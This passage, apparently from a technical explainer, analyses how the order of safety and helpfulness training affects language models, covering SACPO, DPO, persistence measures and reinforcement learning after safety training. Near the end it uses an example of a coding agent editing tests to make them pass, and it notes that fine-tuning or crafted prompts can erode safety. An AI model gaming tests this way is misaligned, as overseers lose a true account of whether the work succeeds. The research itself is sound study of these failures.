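If the reference model gives a reply a probability of exactly zero, no reward can raise that probability, because zero times any finite factor is still zero. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) includes a formal proof that, with bounded rewards, the reference model and the optimal model give zero probability to exactly the same replies.

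Enforcing a constraint has the same effect as giving the forbidden reply zero probability. If a filter removes the address from the available replies, reward training at 0.25 can only shift probability between the message and the refusal, and the message ends up with 99%. The same kind of constraint keeps Wachi and Sui's rover out of uncertified cells.

Inherited safety leaves unsafe replies with a small but nonzero probability. If the penalty is weak enough, later reward training can still make an unsafe reply the most likely one. This might never happen in practice, because reinforcement learning usually trains on the model's own responses and may never sample a reply that has become very rare. This protection is partial and depends on luck and on how many responses the model generates during training.

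Safety training of this kind can't reduce a reply's probability to zero either. The factor $\exp(\lambda g/\beta)$ is positive for any finite safety score, so a developer who wants to rule out a reply completely needs another method, such as a filter.

### What the proof assumes

The address example shows what can go wrong when a premise fails. Unless the table lists other values, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are still 1, and the model should end up giving out the address 33% of the time.

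| Premise | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Each stage reaches its exact optimum | If the second stage makes only half the change in log-probabilities that it should, the address ends at 21% with safety first and 57% with reward first. |
| The second stage uses the first stage's model as its reference | If the reward stage uses the original model instead, the address ends at 78%, as if the safety stage had never happened. |
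| The multiplier is right | With $\lambda=0.5$, every order ends at 57%. |
| The data give accurate scores | If the safety data imply a score of −1 for the address instead of −2, every order again ends at 57%. |
| The model can represent the solution | Training on one prompt changes the replies to others, so one stage can undo another's work. |
| The penalty is the reverse KL divergence | With the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two models in the formula, the address ends at 51% with safety first, 31% with reward first and 32% with joint training. |

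A wrong multiplier or inaccurate data affects every order equally, so two schedules can give the same result and both be unsafe. The other failures can make the order matter. For example, the order can matter under a different divergence, because the proof needs the exponential of a sum to split into a product, and Wachi and colleagues note that this works only for the reverse KL penalty.

They also bound the damage from inaccurate scores and multipliers. They assume that the true reward and safety scores are linear in a set of known features, and they combine the possible errors for each reply into one quantity,

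$$\Gamma=\text{error in } r+\lambda^{*}\times\text{error in } g+B\times\text{error in }\lambda,$$

where $\lambda^{*}$ is the right multiplier and $B$ is the largest size a safety score can have. The bounds on lost reward and on the safety violation both contain the factor $\exp(2\Gamma/\beta)$. If $\Gamma$ is 0.5, this factor is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ but about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. A weak penalty therefore makes the guarantees very sensitive to small mistakes.

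The safety bound shrinks to zero as the safety data improve, but the reward bound doesn't. With perfect scores and the right multiplier, the method would find the best possible model and lose nothing, yet the reward bound would still be $\lambda^{*}(B-b)$. These bounds are more useful for showing which errors matter than for predicting how well a real model will do.

### A proof that staging can be worse

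Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, appear to prove the opposite. They show that for some datasets, DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning stays a fixed distance from the best trade-off between the two, however long each stage runs. Alternating between the two methods reaches it.

Their example is a model with one adjustable number, $\theta$, and two prompts with two possible replies each. The model gives the preferred reply to the DPO prompt with probability $\sigma(-\theta/2)$ and the target reply to the fine-tuning prompt with probability $\sigma(\theta/2)$. These probabilities add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount.

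DPO pushes $\theta$ down from zero, and fine-tuning then pushes it back up. The proof shows that, with enough steps, the second push is at least as large as the first, so $\theta$ ends at zero or above and the preferred reply has a probability of at most 50%. If both losses count equally, the average loss is lowest at $\theta=-5$, which gives the preferred reply a 92% chance and the fine-tuning target only 8%. Even the best model therefore does badly on one of the two prompts.

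The example breaks two of SACPO's premises. One is that the second stage penalizes changes from the first stage's model, which supervised fine-tuning does not do. Its loss depends only on how well the model imitates the examples, so the optimum is the same wherever training starts. If 80% of the examples in a fine-tuning dataset included the address, a model that learned the dataset perfectly would give out the address 80% of the time, whatever its earlier safety training.

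The other condition is that the model can represent the solution. SACPO's formula adjusts each prompt's replies separately, so training on one prompt would not affect the other. In the tiny model, a single number controls the replies to both prompts, so training on one also affects the other.

Of these failures, the missing penalty makes the order matter. If the second stage measured its changes from the first stage's model, as DPO can, each stage would shift $\theta$ by a fixed amount, provided its loss had a minimum, and the order wouldn't matter even with one adjustable number. The result could still be worse than joint training because the two prompts would still conflict over the same number.

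There is also evidence that order matters in larger models. *SRFT* (2025) compared both orders of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks, and found consistently worse results when fine-tuning came second. Fine-tuning also seemed to have less effect on models already trained with reinforcement learning.

*On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (Niu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two stages interfere in either order. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raises the fine-tuning loss, and fine-tuning after reinforcement learning lowers the reward. This doesn't contradict SACPO's theorem, since both orders in the address example ended at the same model even though reward training undid part of the safety training.

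### Alternating between the two losses

The most direct joint method computes both losses at every update. Fernando and colleagues found that this took up to 58% longer than sequential training on Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They propose two methods that need less computation.

ALRIGHT chooses one loss at random before each update, picking DPO with a fixed probability $p$. On average, its updates point in the same direction as those for the weighted sum

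$$p\,f_{\text{DPO}}+(1-p)\,f_{\text{SFT}},$$

where $f_{\text{DPO}}$ and $f_{\text{SFT}}$ are the losses for DPO and supervised fine-tuning. For a simplified model that adjusts only its final layer, they prove that the expected gap from the best weighted sum shrinks in proportion to $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates.

MAXRIGHT trains on whichever weighted loss is further above its minimum. The developer must first estimate the two minimums with separate training runs. In the main experiments, MAXRIGHT compared the losses only once every ten updates to save time. It resembles CRPO, the alternating method that checks every cost before an update, but it balances two losses instead of enforcing a limit.

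They tested these methods on Llama 3 8B, using general instruction data for fine-tuning and human preference data for DPO. The table shows the results when both losses had equal weight. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo chose the model's answer over the human-preferred answer in the dataset.

| Training | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 72.8% | 65.6% |
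| Both losses at every update | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| ALRIGHT | 72.7% | 85.8% |
| MAXRIGHT | 73.4% | 86.1% |

Joint training clearly had the better win rate, but forgetting may not be the whole reason. DPO came second here, the reverse of the order in the theorem, so the sequential models should have been at their best on human preferences. Forgetting the fine-tuning examples may still have lowered their win rate, because GPT-4 wrote those examples and a GPT-4 judge may score answers in that style higher. The sequential models might also have trained for too long, because their runs had no stopping rule, while the joint runs stopped once they reached a target. The experiment didn't measure safety separately, and it doesn't show whether safety training should come first.

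### SACPO on Alpaca-7B

Wachi and colleagues tested SACPO on the same version of Alpaca-7B that Dai and colleagues had used for Safe RLHF. Each stage took about an hour on eight GPUs.

GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, judging helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and harmlessness on 83 adversarial ones. A win rate of 50% means no change from the starting model. In the table, "penalty" is the weight on keeping the trained model close to the stage's reference model.

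| Training | Helpfulness penalty | Safety penalty | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, first version | – | – | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 0.1 | – | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Safety only | – | 0.01 | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.1 | 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.01 | 67.2% | 80.7% |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.01 | 0.01 | 42.8% | 69.6% |

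Only one pair of runs used the same two penalties in opposite orders, so it is the only direct test of the theorem. (The paper's results table shows 0.05 for two of the safety-first runs, but according to its list of settings, one of them used 0.1.) The two models scored fairly close to each other, with the safety-first model slightly ahead on both measures. When safety training came first, harmlessness fell only from 81.1% to 80.7% during helpfulness training.

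The last row is an exception that Wachi and colleagues could not explain. With a helpfulness penalty ten times weaker, harmlessness fell to 69.6%, much as the address example with mismatched penalties would suggest. But helpfulness also fell below the starting model's level, even though that stage trained only for helpfulness. They suggest that the model may have been unable to represent the solution, or that DPO may have failed to find it.

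It's unclear whether the order contributed to this. All the helpfulness-first runs used a helpfulness penalty of 0.1, so none of them used 0.01 for both stages. Two stages with such weak penalties might have damaged the model in either order.

The training method mattered more than the order. When KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, replaced DPO in the safety stage, harmlessness ended between 45% and 53%. With DPO it ended between 57% and 81%, depending on the penalty. It is unclear why KTO did so badly here when it worked well in the helpfulness stage.

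In further experiments with Llama 2 and Pythia models, helpfulness training made the models less safe, and a later safety stage more than reversed that loss. These experiments didn't test the opposite order.

### Choosing the multiplier afterwards

Safe RLHF adjusts its multiplier during training, but SACPO needs its multiplier set before the second stage begins. Updating it repeatedly would mean retraining the model and relying on noisy safety tests each time. P-SACPO, a practical variant, avoids this by running the safety stage with a multiplier that is deliberately too high, then averaging the weights of the models from before and after that stage.

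There is a good reason to expect this to work. Let $\bar\lambda$ be the high multiplier and $q$ the share of the safer model in the average. If the developer averaged the two models' log-probabilities instead of their weights, the result would be

$$\pi_q(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r+q\bar\lambda g}{\beta}\Big),$$

which is exactly the solution for a multiplier of $q\bar\lambda$. Averaging the weights of a neural network only approximates this, but it gives a single model and needs no more training.

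With a 75% share of the safer model, P-SACPO reached win rates of 76.4% for helpfulness and 76.8% for harmlessness. The safer model alone had 62.7% and 79.3%, so averaging recovered 13.7 points of helpfulness and lost 2.5 points of harmlessness. The developer still has to test several averages to find one that meets the safety limit.

### How far to trust the comparison

Several SACPO models beat the first version of Safe RLHF on both measures, using the same data. Later versions of Safe RLHF used more data, so the first is the fairest comparison. But SACPO also replaced Safe RLHF's two scoring models and reinforcement learning with DPO, and Wachi and colleagues tried several penalties. The result shows that a staged method can compete with a well-known joint one, but we would need a comparison with a joint version of DPO to show that staging caused the improvement.

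Wachi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge every answer three times, and their error bars cover only the variation between those judgments. Using just 83 or 129 prompts adds roughly another 4 percentage points of uncertainty to each win rate, about the size of the helpfulness gap between the two orders. The test could therefore have missed a real order effect of several points.

The two measures also overlap. When judging harmlessness, GPT-4 is instructed that an already safe answer should also aim to be more helpful, so the harmlessness score may partly reflect helpfulness. Safety also affected the helpfulness scores in early tests, where GPT-4 rated some safety-trained models as more helpful than Wachi and colleagues thought they were, so they judged helpfulness on ordinary prompts, where a refusal is rarely the right answer.

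## Preference training in different orders: the experiments

Wachi and colleagues directly tested order only once, with a single pair of runs. Two studies from 2026 focus on order, and a third compares both orders in an appendix. All three use DPO with LoRA. In the two main studies, each stage penalizes changes from the model it starts with, as the order-independence theorem requires.

### Four pairs of objectives

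Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two objectives in a row, then repeated the training in the opposite order. They did this with four datasets:

- HH-RLHF has separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.
- PKU-SafeRLHF covers the same two qualities, but many of its harmlessness pairs set a refusal against a clearly unsafe answer.
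- HelpSteer2 supplied pairs for verbosity and coherence.
- UltraFeedback supplied pairs for instruction following and honesty.

Each stage made one pass through its data, which was up to 9,000 pairs for the safety datasets, and $\beta$ was 0.3 throughout.

The models didn't write any answers for the evaluation. Instead, the researchers took pairs left out of training and computed a reward margin for each:

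$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before either stage, $y_w$ the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one. A margin of 0 means that training hasn't changed the model's preference between the two. A margin of 0.925 means that the odds of the better answer against the worse one have grown about 22-fold.

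The table tracks the objective trained first. "Pairs above zero" is the share of pairs on which the model now favors the better answer more than it did originally, so 50% is neutral.

| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | Margin after stage 1 | After stage 2 | Pairs above zero, stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 0.925 | 0.707 | 67.0% | 61.4% |
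| HH-RLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 0.731 | 0.228 | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 14.071 | 16.930 | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 0.622 | 1.230 | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 4.048 | 3.776 | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 0.925 | 0.720 | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions | Honesty | 8.195 | 15.114 | 85.1% | 87.8% |
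| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instructions | 5.331 | 13.114 | 82.4% | 84.1% |

On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness margin fell by 23.6% after helpfulness training, and the helpfulness margin fell by 68.8% after harmlessness training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness rose after helpfulness training. On UltraFeedback, each objective also rose during training on the other.

For helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average margin doubled, but the share of pairs with a margin above zero fell by 10 points. This can happen when the margin rises a lot for a few pairs and falls for many others. Bhandari and colleagues take the falling share as the clearer sign that the model became less helpful.

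### Forgetting without much of an order effect

The two finished models are quite similar, although their losses on HH-RLHF make the order look important. Both objectives were also scored after the first stage, which shows each dataset's separate effect. If each dataset shifted the margins by a fixed amount, as in Tamine and colleagues' theorem, the final margin would be the sum of the two effects in either order.

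| Margin | Effect of harmlessness data alone | Effect of helpfulness data alone | Sum | Actual, harmless first | Actual, helpful first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless | +0.925 | −0.362 | 0.563 | 0.707 | 0.609 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | −0.508 | +0.731 | 0.223 | 0.283 | 0.228 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless | +14.071 | +1.318 | 15.389 | 16.930 | 13.184 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful | +0.761 | +0.622 | 1.383 | 1.575 | 1.230 |

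The sums approximate the actual margins fairly well, with differences of at most 27%. They also explain why helpfulness seemed so easily lost on HH-RLHF. The harmlessness data lowered the helpfulness margin by about the same amount whether they came first (0.508) or second (0.503), and the helpfulness data reduced harmlessness less in either position. A large loss in the second stage therefore doesn't mean that the opposite order would have produced a better model.

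On both safety datasets, the model that learned harmlessness first finished slightly ahead on both margins, as Wachi and colleagues' safety-first model did in their matched test. But each order was run only once, and the shares of pairs with margins above zero differ by only 0.5 to 2.4 points between orders. With 1,000 test pairs, differences that small could easily be chance.

Bhandari and colleagues explain the different patterns by the strength of each objective's signal and the compatibility of the two objectives. On HelpSteer2, the margins for verbosity and coherence fell by similar amounts, 0.273 and 0.205. But verbosity had a stronger signal, with a starting margin of 4.048, so it lost only 6.7% of its margin, while coherence lost 22.2%.

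The harmlessness signal in PKU-SafeRLHF was about 15 times as strong as in HH-RLHF, so it could have withstood a much larger loss. But the preferred answers in the helpfulness data were mostly benign, and training on them alone raised the harmlessness margin by 1.318. The second stage was in effect some extra safety training, so we can learn little from this result about whether a strong safety signal survives training that works against it.

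### Changes in individual pairs

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counts the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly afterward, with a correction for lucky guesses. Average scores can hide these losses, since a model that forgets one US president and learns another has the same score as before. The paper found mostly low to moderate forgetting across common post-training methods, but it measured knowledge and reasoning rather than safety.

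Bhandari and colleagues track a margin for each preference pair, because these pairs don't have right answers that flip to wrong ones. The margin is the average log-probability per token of the better answer minus that of the worse answer. Averaging per token stops long answers from dominating. They sort the pairs into four equal groups by their margin after stage 1 and measure how much each group's margin changes in stage 2. In this table, a positive number is a loss.

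| Objective learned first | Weakest preferences | Second group | Third group | Strongest preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless | +0.025 | +0.024 | −0.005 | +0.009 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 0.000 | +0.044 | +0.030 | +0.093 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless | −0.032 | −0.055 | −0.084 | −0.151 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | −0.019 | −0.048 | −0.234 | −1.027 |

Harmlessness training on HH-RLHF did the most damage to the helpfulness preferences the model held most strongly, but on PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback, the strongest preferences gained the most.

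Some of the HH-RLHF pattern could come from the sorting itself. Pairs that happen to have an unusually high margin after one stage will tend to have a margin closer to average after the next stage, regardless of the training. This can't explain the other two datasets, where the highest margins rose further.

The averages also combine pairs that improved with pairs that got worse. When helpfulness training followed harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, 47.5% of the harmlessness pairs improved even though the average got worse. A developer who cares about a particular kind of harm would need to check the pairs about that harm separately.

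### Testing for direct conflict

One possible cause of forgetting is that the updates for the second objective directly undo those for the first. Let $g_1$ be the gradient of the old objective's loss and $g_2$ the gradient of the new one's. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the new objective changes the old loss by about

$$-\eta\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. If they point in opposite directions, the cosine is −1 and the old loss rises as fast as it can. If they are at right angles, the cosine is 0 and the step has almost no immediate effect on the old objective.

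Bhandari and colleagues measured this angle five to eight times during each second stage. The average cosines ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, so the gradients were almost exactly at right angles in every run. This counts against direct conflict, because the cosine should have been clearly negative if helpfulness training reversed the safety updates. They propose that the model drifts indirectly, or forgets because it no longer sees the earlier data, though they call the evidence suggestive.

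It is weaker than it looks. A gradient from a small batch of examples is mostly noise specific to those examples. Suppose only a tenth of each gradient's length lies along a direction shared by its whole dataset. If the shared directions of two datasets were exactly opposed, their gradients would still have a cosine of only about $-0.1\times0.1=-0.01$. Over hundreds of steps, the noise averages out while the opposing components accumulate.

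On UltraFeedback, the two objectives clearly help each other, since training on instruction following alone raised the honesty margin to 7.471. Yet the cosines were close to zero, at +0.004 and −0.001. Because the cosines did not reflect this strong cooperation, they could also miss conflict.

They also compared the second stage's changes to the LoRA adapter (the set of extra weights that LoRA trains) with the adapter from the first stage, and again found the two at right angles. But an adapter starts with random numbers in it. With the software's default settings, those numbers alone would give this adapter a length of about 48.9, and the first-stage adapters had lengths of 48.8 to 49.4. The comparison therefore mostly shows that the second stage's changes are unrelated to the random starting values, and can't show whether those changes reversed what the model had learned.

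### Safety for agents

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies models that act instead of just answering. The experiments use ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools such as email or medical records. Most requests are legitimate, so safety rarely means refusing. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of metformin for a patient but doesn't say how much. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and updated the record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

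Two other language models graded each attempt from 0 to 3, separately for safety and helpfulness. The guess scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, while the question scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. A refusal usually scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, but refusing to send firefighters to a burning house could be unsafe.

All the open-weight models in the study scored poorly on safety from the start, because they tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut had expected them to start out safe and lose that safety during helpfulness training, but the experiment had to begin by making them safer.

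To get training data, Plaut ran 27 models or variants on every task and paired attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Plaut then trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on safety only, helpfulness only, one after the other in both orders, or both at once. For training on both at once, the better attempt in each pair was the one with the higher average of its safety and helpfulness scores. Each of three different splits used half of the tasks for training and half for testing. Models trained on one grader's scores were tested with the other grader, so they couldn't do well just by learning one grader's quirks.

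The table shows scores at $\beta=0.05$, averaged over the four models and both graders.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

### The persistence measure

Plaut measures how much of the safety training survives as

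$$\text{safety persistence}=\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}.$$

Here $S$ is the model trained only on safety, $H$ is the model trained only on helpfulness, and $S,H$ is the model trained on safety and then helpfulness. A value of 1 means helpfulness training did not reduce the model's safety, and 0 means the model is no safer than if it had never had safety training.

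For Phi 4, the largest of the four models, the safety scores at $\beta=0.05$ were 2.66 after safety training, 1.55 after helpfulness training and 2.39 after both in that order. Its safety persistence was therefore

$$\frac{2.39-1.55}{2.66-1.55}=0.76.$$

Helpfulness persistence is calculated the same way, but with safety and helpfulness swapped. Phi 4's helpfulness was 2.55 after helpfulness training alone, 1.66 after safety training alone, and 2.02 after helpfulness training followed by safety training, so its helpfulness persistence was 0.40.

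Averaged over the four models, safety persistence was 0.84 at both penalty weights, so 84% of the safety gain survived. Helpfulness persistence was only 0.11 at $\beta=0.05$ and 0.04 at $\beta=0.1$, and neither differs clearly from zero. Plaut points out that the reference-model penalty doesn't explain why the safety gain survived, because the same penalty applied in the first stage, when the models changed much more.

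The two orders ended close together, near the safe end of the range, so these numbers don't show that safety training lasts and helpfulness training doesn't. Suppose both orders produce the same model, 85% of the way from the helpfulness-only model to the safety-only one on each score. Safety persistence is then 0.85 and helpfulness persistence is 0.15, even though the order made no difference, because the safety data had more effect than the helpfulness data.

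The helpfulness data may have had very little effect. Training on them alone left average helpfulness almost unchanged, at 2.21 compared with 2.22 before. Training on them after safety training recovered only 0.14 of the 0.73-point gap between the safety-only and helpfulness-only models. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was generally ineffective but hasn't ruled it out. If it was ineffective, the high safety persistence shows only that weak training does little to undo earlier safety training.

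The 84% is also an average over two graders whose results differ considerably. The models kept all of their safety gain by the Qwen grader's scores, but by GPT-5 mini's they kept about 72% at $\beta=0.05$ and 69% at $\beta=0.1$. GPT-5 mini itself behaves much more safely on these tasks, so it may be the better judge of risk, but the two groups of models also trained on different data.

### Training on both at once

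Across Plaut's models, larger gains in safety came with larger losses in helpfulness. A straight line accounts for 77% of the variation ($R^2=0.77$), and models trained on both goals at once fall on the same line as models trained in stages.

Better compromises between safety and helpfulness were available. GPT-5.1, whose attempts were among the training data, scored 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness with the Qwen grader. The strategy is also simple, as an agent can often do well by looking up what it needs and offering the user clear options before it acts.

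The result is disappointing for joint training, but the test wasn't fair. Few attempts were both much safer and much more helpful than another attempt at the same task, so the joint datasets had only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, compared with more than 10,000 for each separate goal. Plaut made three passes through the joint data to compensate, but repeating examples isn't the same as having more of them. The joint objective was also a plain average of two scores, with no safety limit or Lagrange multiplier, so the experiment doesn't show how a method like Safe RLHF would perform.

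### When the last stage wins

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a real difference between the orders. They trained a Llama 3 model on harmlessness pairs from SafeRLHF and helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback. The harmless rate is the share of acceptable answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The helpfulness win rate is how often the trained model's answers were judged better than the starting model's.

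| DPO training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 75.1% | 62.4% |
| Mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |

Whichever goal was trained last did better. Safety persistence comes to 0.35 and helpfulness persistence to 0.64, the reverse of the ToolEmu pattern. Mixing the data gave almost the same result as training on harmlessness first, so joint training had no advantage here either.

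The 56.5% harmless rate for the harmlessness-first baseline in this table is in doubt. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) seem to report the same baseline at 66.5% in *OrthAlign*, a paper with some of the same authors, but elsewhere they give an average score that fits 56.5%. If 66.5% is right, safety persistence rises to 0.54, and the gap in harmlessness between the orders shrinks from 19 points to 9, still in favor of training harmlessness last.

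Both papers also propose ways to protect the first stage. Lin and colleagues restrict the second stage's updates to directions that the first stage barely used, much as NSPO protects general skills. After harmlessness and then helpfulness training, their model was still harmless 88.1% of the time. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that updates for different objectives are already at right angles, because then the restriction should make little difference.

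Huang and colleagues change the data instead. They write prompts that combine an ordinary request with a dangerous one, such as a chemistry question followed by a request for bomb-making instructions. A good response has to help with the ordinary part and refuse the dangerous one. Replacing the safety-only prompts of ordinary DPO with these made the order almost irrelevant for harmlessness, at least on AdvBench's fairly direct requests, where the harmless rate was above 99% in both orders. Helpfulness still depended on the order, at 73.2% when it was trained last and 64.4% when it was trained first.

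### Why the results differ

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Bhandari and colleagues compare each model with the original, while persistence is measured against a model trained only on the other goal. The table puts all the results on the persistence scale, using the share of pairs above zero for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Experiment | Safety persistence | Helpfulness persistence |
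|---|---|---|
| ToolEmu, $\beta=0.05$ | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| ToolEmu, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback | 0.35 or 0.54 | 0.64 |

The HH-RLHF result, which looked like forgetting, is close to the ToolEmu result for safety, and the outlier is the last row.

Part of the remaining difference comes from how safety is defined. Helpfulness training can teach a chat model to comply with dangerous requests, whereas an agent that checks a dose before changing it can be both safe and fairly helpful. Plaut also removed every mention of safety from the helpfulness grader's instructions and found almost no correlation between helpfulness and safety scores in the training data. Helpfulness training was therefore unlikely to make the agents reckless, and on its own it made them slightly safer.

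Signal strength can't be the whole explanation, since the experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF and on SafeRLHF with UltraFeedback used the same kind of safety data, yet harmlessness rose slightly during helpfulness training in the first and fell sharply in the second. The helpfulness data probably matter more. PKU-SafeRLHF's helpfulness pairs made the model more harmless on their own, while UltraFeedback's made it less so. Huang and colleagues also made three passes through the data in each stage instead of one, at twice the learning rate, and a longer second stage has more chance to override the first.

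The evaluations also differ in what they measure. Log-probabilities show which of two given answers a model is more likely to write, but it may write neither. Suppose a refusal starts with a probability of $10^{-20}$ and a harmful answer with $10^{-22}$. If training lowers these to $10^{-25}$ and $10^{-30}$, the margin in favor of the refusal grows, but both answers become less likely, and whatever replaces them could be harmful. The rising harmlessness margin on PKU-SafeRLHF therefore might not mean that the model behaves more safely. ToolEmu and AdvBench measure behavior, though other models judge it.

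### Larger models, longer training and attackers

None of the models in the two main studies had more than 14 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning might cause more forgetting than LoRA. Plaut got similar results with LoRA ranks of 16 and 64, but couldn't run full fine-tuning on the available hardware. Even with LoRA, the ToolEmu experiments took roughly 400 GPU-days.

DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, and most of these stages made a single pass through it. A long run of reinforcement learning gives a model many more chances to learn unsafe actions that earn reward. The models' safety scores on ToolEmu might hold up much less well under that kind of training.

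Neither main study tested the finished models against attempts to get around their safety training. The persistence figures come from ordinary ToolEmu tasks and fixed pairs of answers. A model could keep 84% of its safety gain on those tasks and still have become much easier to manipulate with a carefully worded prompt, or to make unsafe again with a little hostile fine-tuning.

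## Reinforcement learning on tasks after safety training

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that custom fine-tuning can weaken a safety-trained model's refusals even when the data is harmless, though harmless data did less damage than malicious data.

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model learns from its own answers instead of imitating examples. The reward doesn't measure safety, so it doesn't protect the safe behavior the model learned earlier. It also doesn't directly discourage that behavior, unless unsafe behavior helps an answer pass the check.

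### What the theory predicts

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that inherited safety can survive this stage. Their theorem uses the same exact solution as DPO, with success on the task as the reward. It treats each response as following one of several approaches. An approach $a$ has a fixed chance of success, $g(a)$, and a fixed chance of being safe, $s(a)$. Training multiplies the probability of each approach by $w(a)=\exp(g(a)/\beta)$, so the average safety of the responses changes by

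$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]},$$

where both the covariance and the average use the reference model's probabilities. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

Suppose a coding agent can make a program pass its tests by repairing the program or by editing the tests, and before training it edits the tests 10% of the time. If both approaches pass equally often, it will still edit the tests 10% of the time after training. But if edits always pass and repairs pass only 60% of the time, training with $\beta=0.1$ raises the share of edits to 86%. The theorem therefore predicts that the agent will drift toward the unsafe approach if that approach earns more reward, and that its safe behavior will persist otherwise.

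Cho and colleagues used a weak penalty ($\beta=0.001$) for their largest model. With that penalty, an approach that passed one percentage point more often would go from 10% of responses to over 99.9% at the exact optimum. They stopped training early, so their models probably came nowhere near it. They also prove a worst-case bound on drift, but in the coding example it rules nothing out, because it allows safety to change by 2.5 and a probability can't change by more than 1.

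The theorem is less informative about refusals. The math problems include no requests for help with a crime, so the training objective doesn't cover how the model answers such requests. Whether the model keeps refusing them depends on how training on math problems changes its other answers, which the theorem leaves out.

### Measurements on math and code

Cho and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models about 1,400 harmful prompts from five datasets before and after reinforcement learning, and a classifier labeled each answer harmful or not. After reinforcement learning, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average across all the models, but it rose by 24.8 points for two models that had learned to reason by imitating examples.

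Because the average obscures a relevant difference, this table covers the largest of the five datasets, which has 1,000 prompts. It also includes MATH-500 scores where Cho and colleagues report them.

| Starting model | Next stage | Harmful answers before | After | MATH-500 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | Reinforcement learning, math | 26.1% | 28.2% | 64.6% | 78.2% |
| 7B math base | Reinforcement learning, math | 62.6% | 52.6% | 63.6% | 80.2% |
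| 7B Instruct | Reinforcement learning, math | 14.3% | 17.1% | 77.2% | 76.2% |
| 7B Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% | – | – |
| 32B Instruct | Reinforcement learning, math | 9.9% | 15.7% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| 32B Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% | 81.6% | 93.2% |
| 32B Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% | 81.6% | 91.6% |

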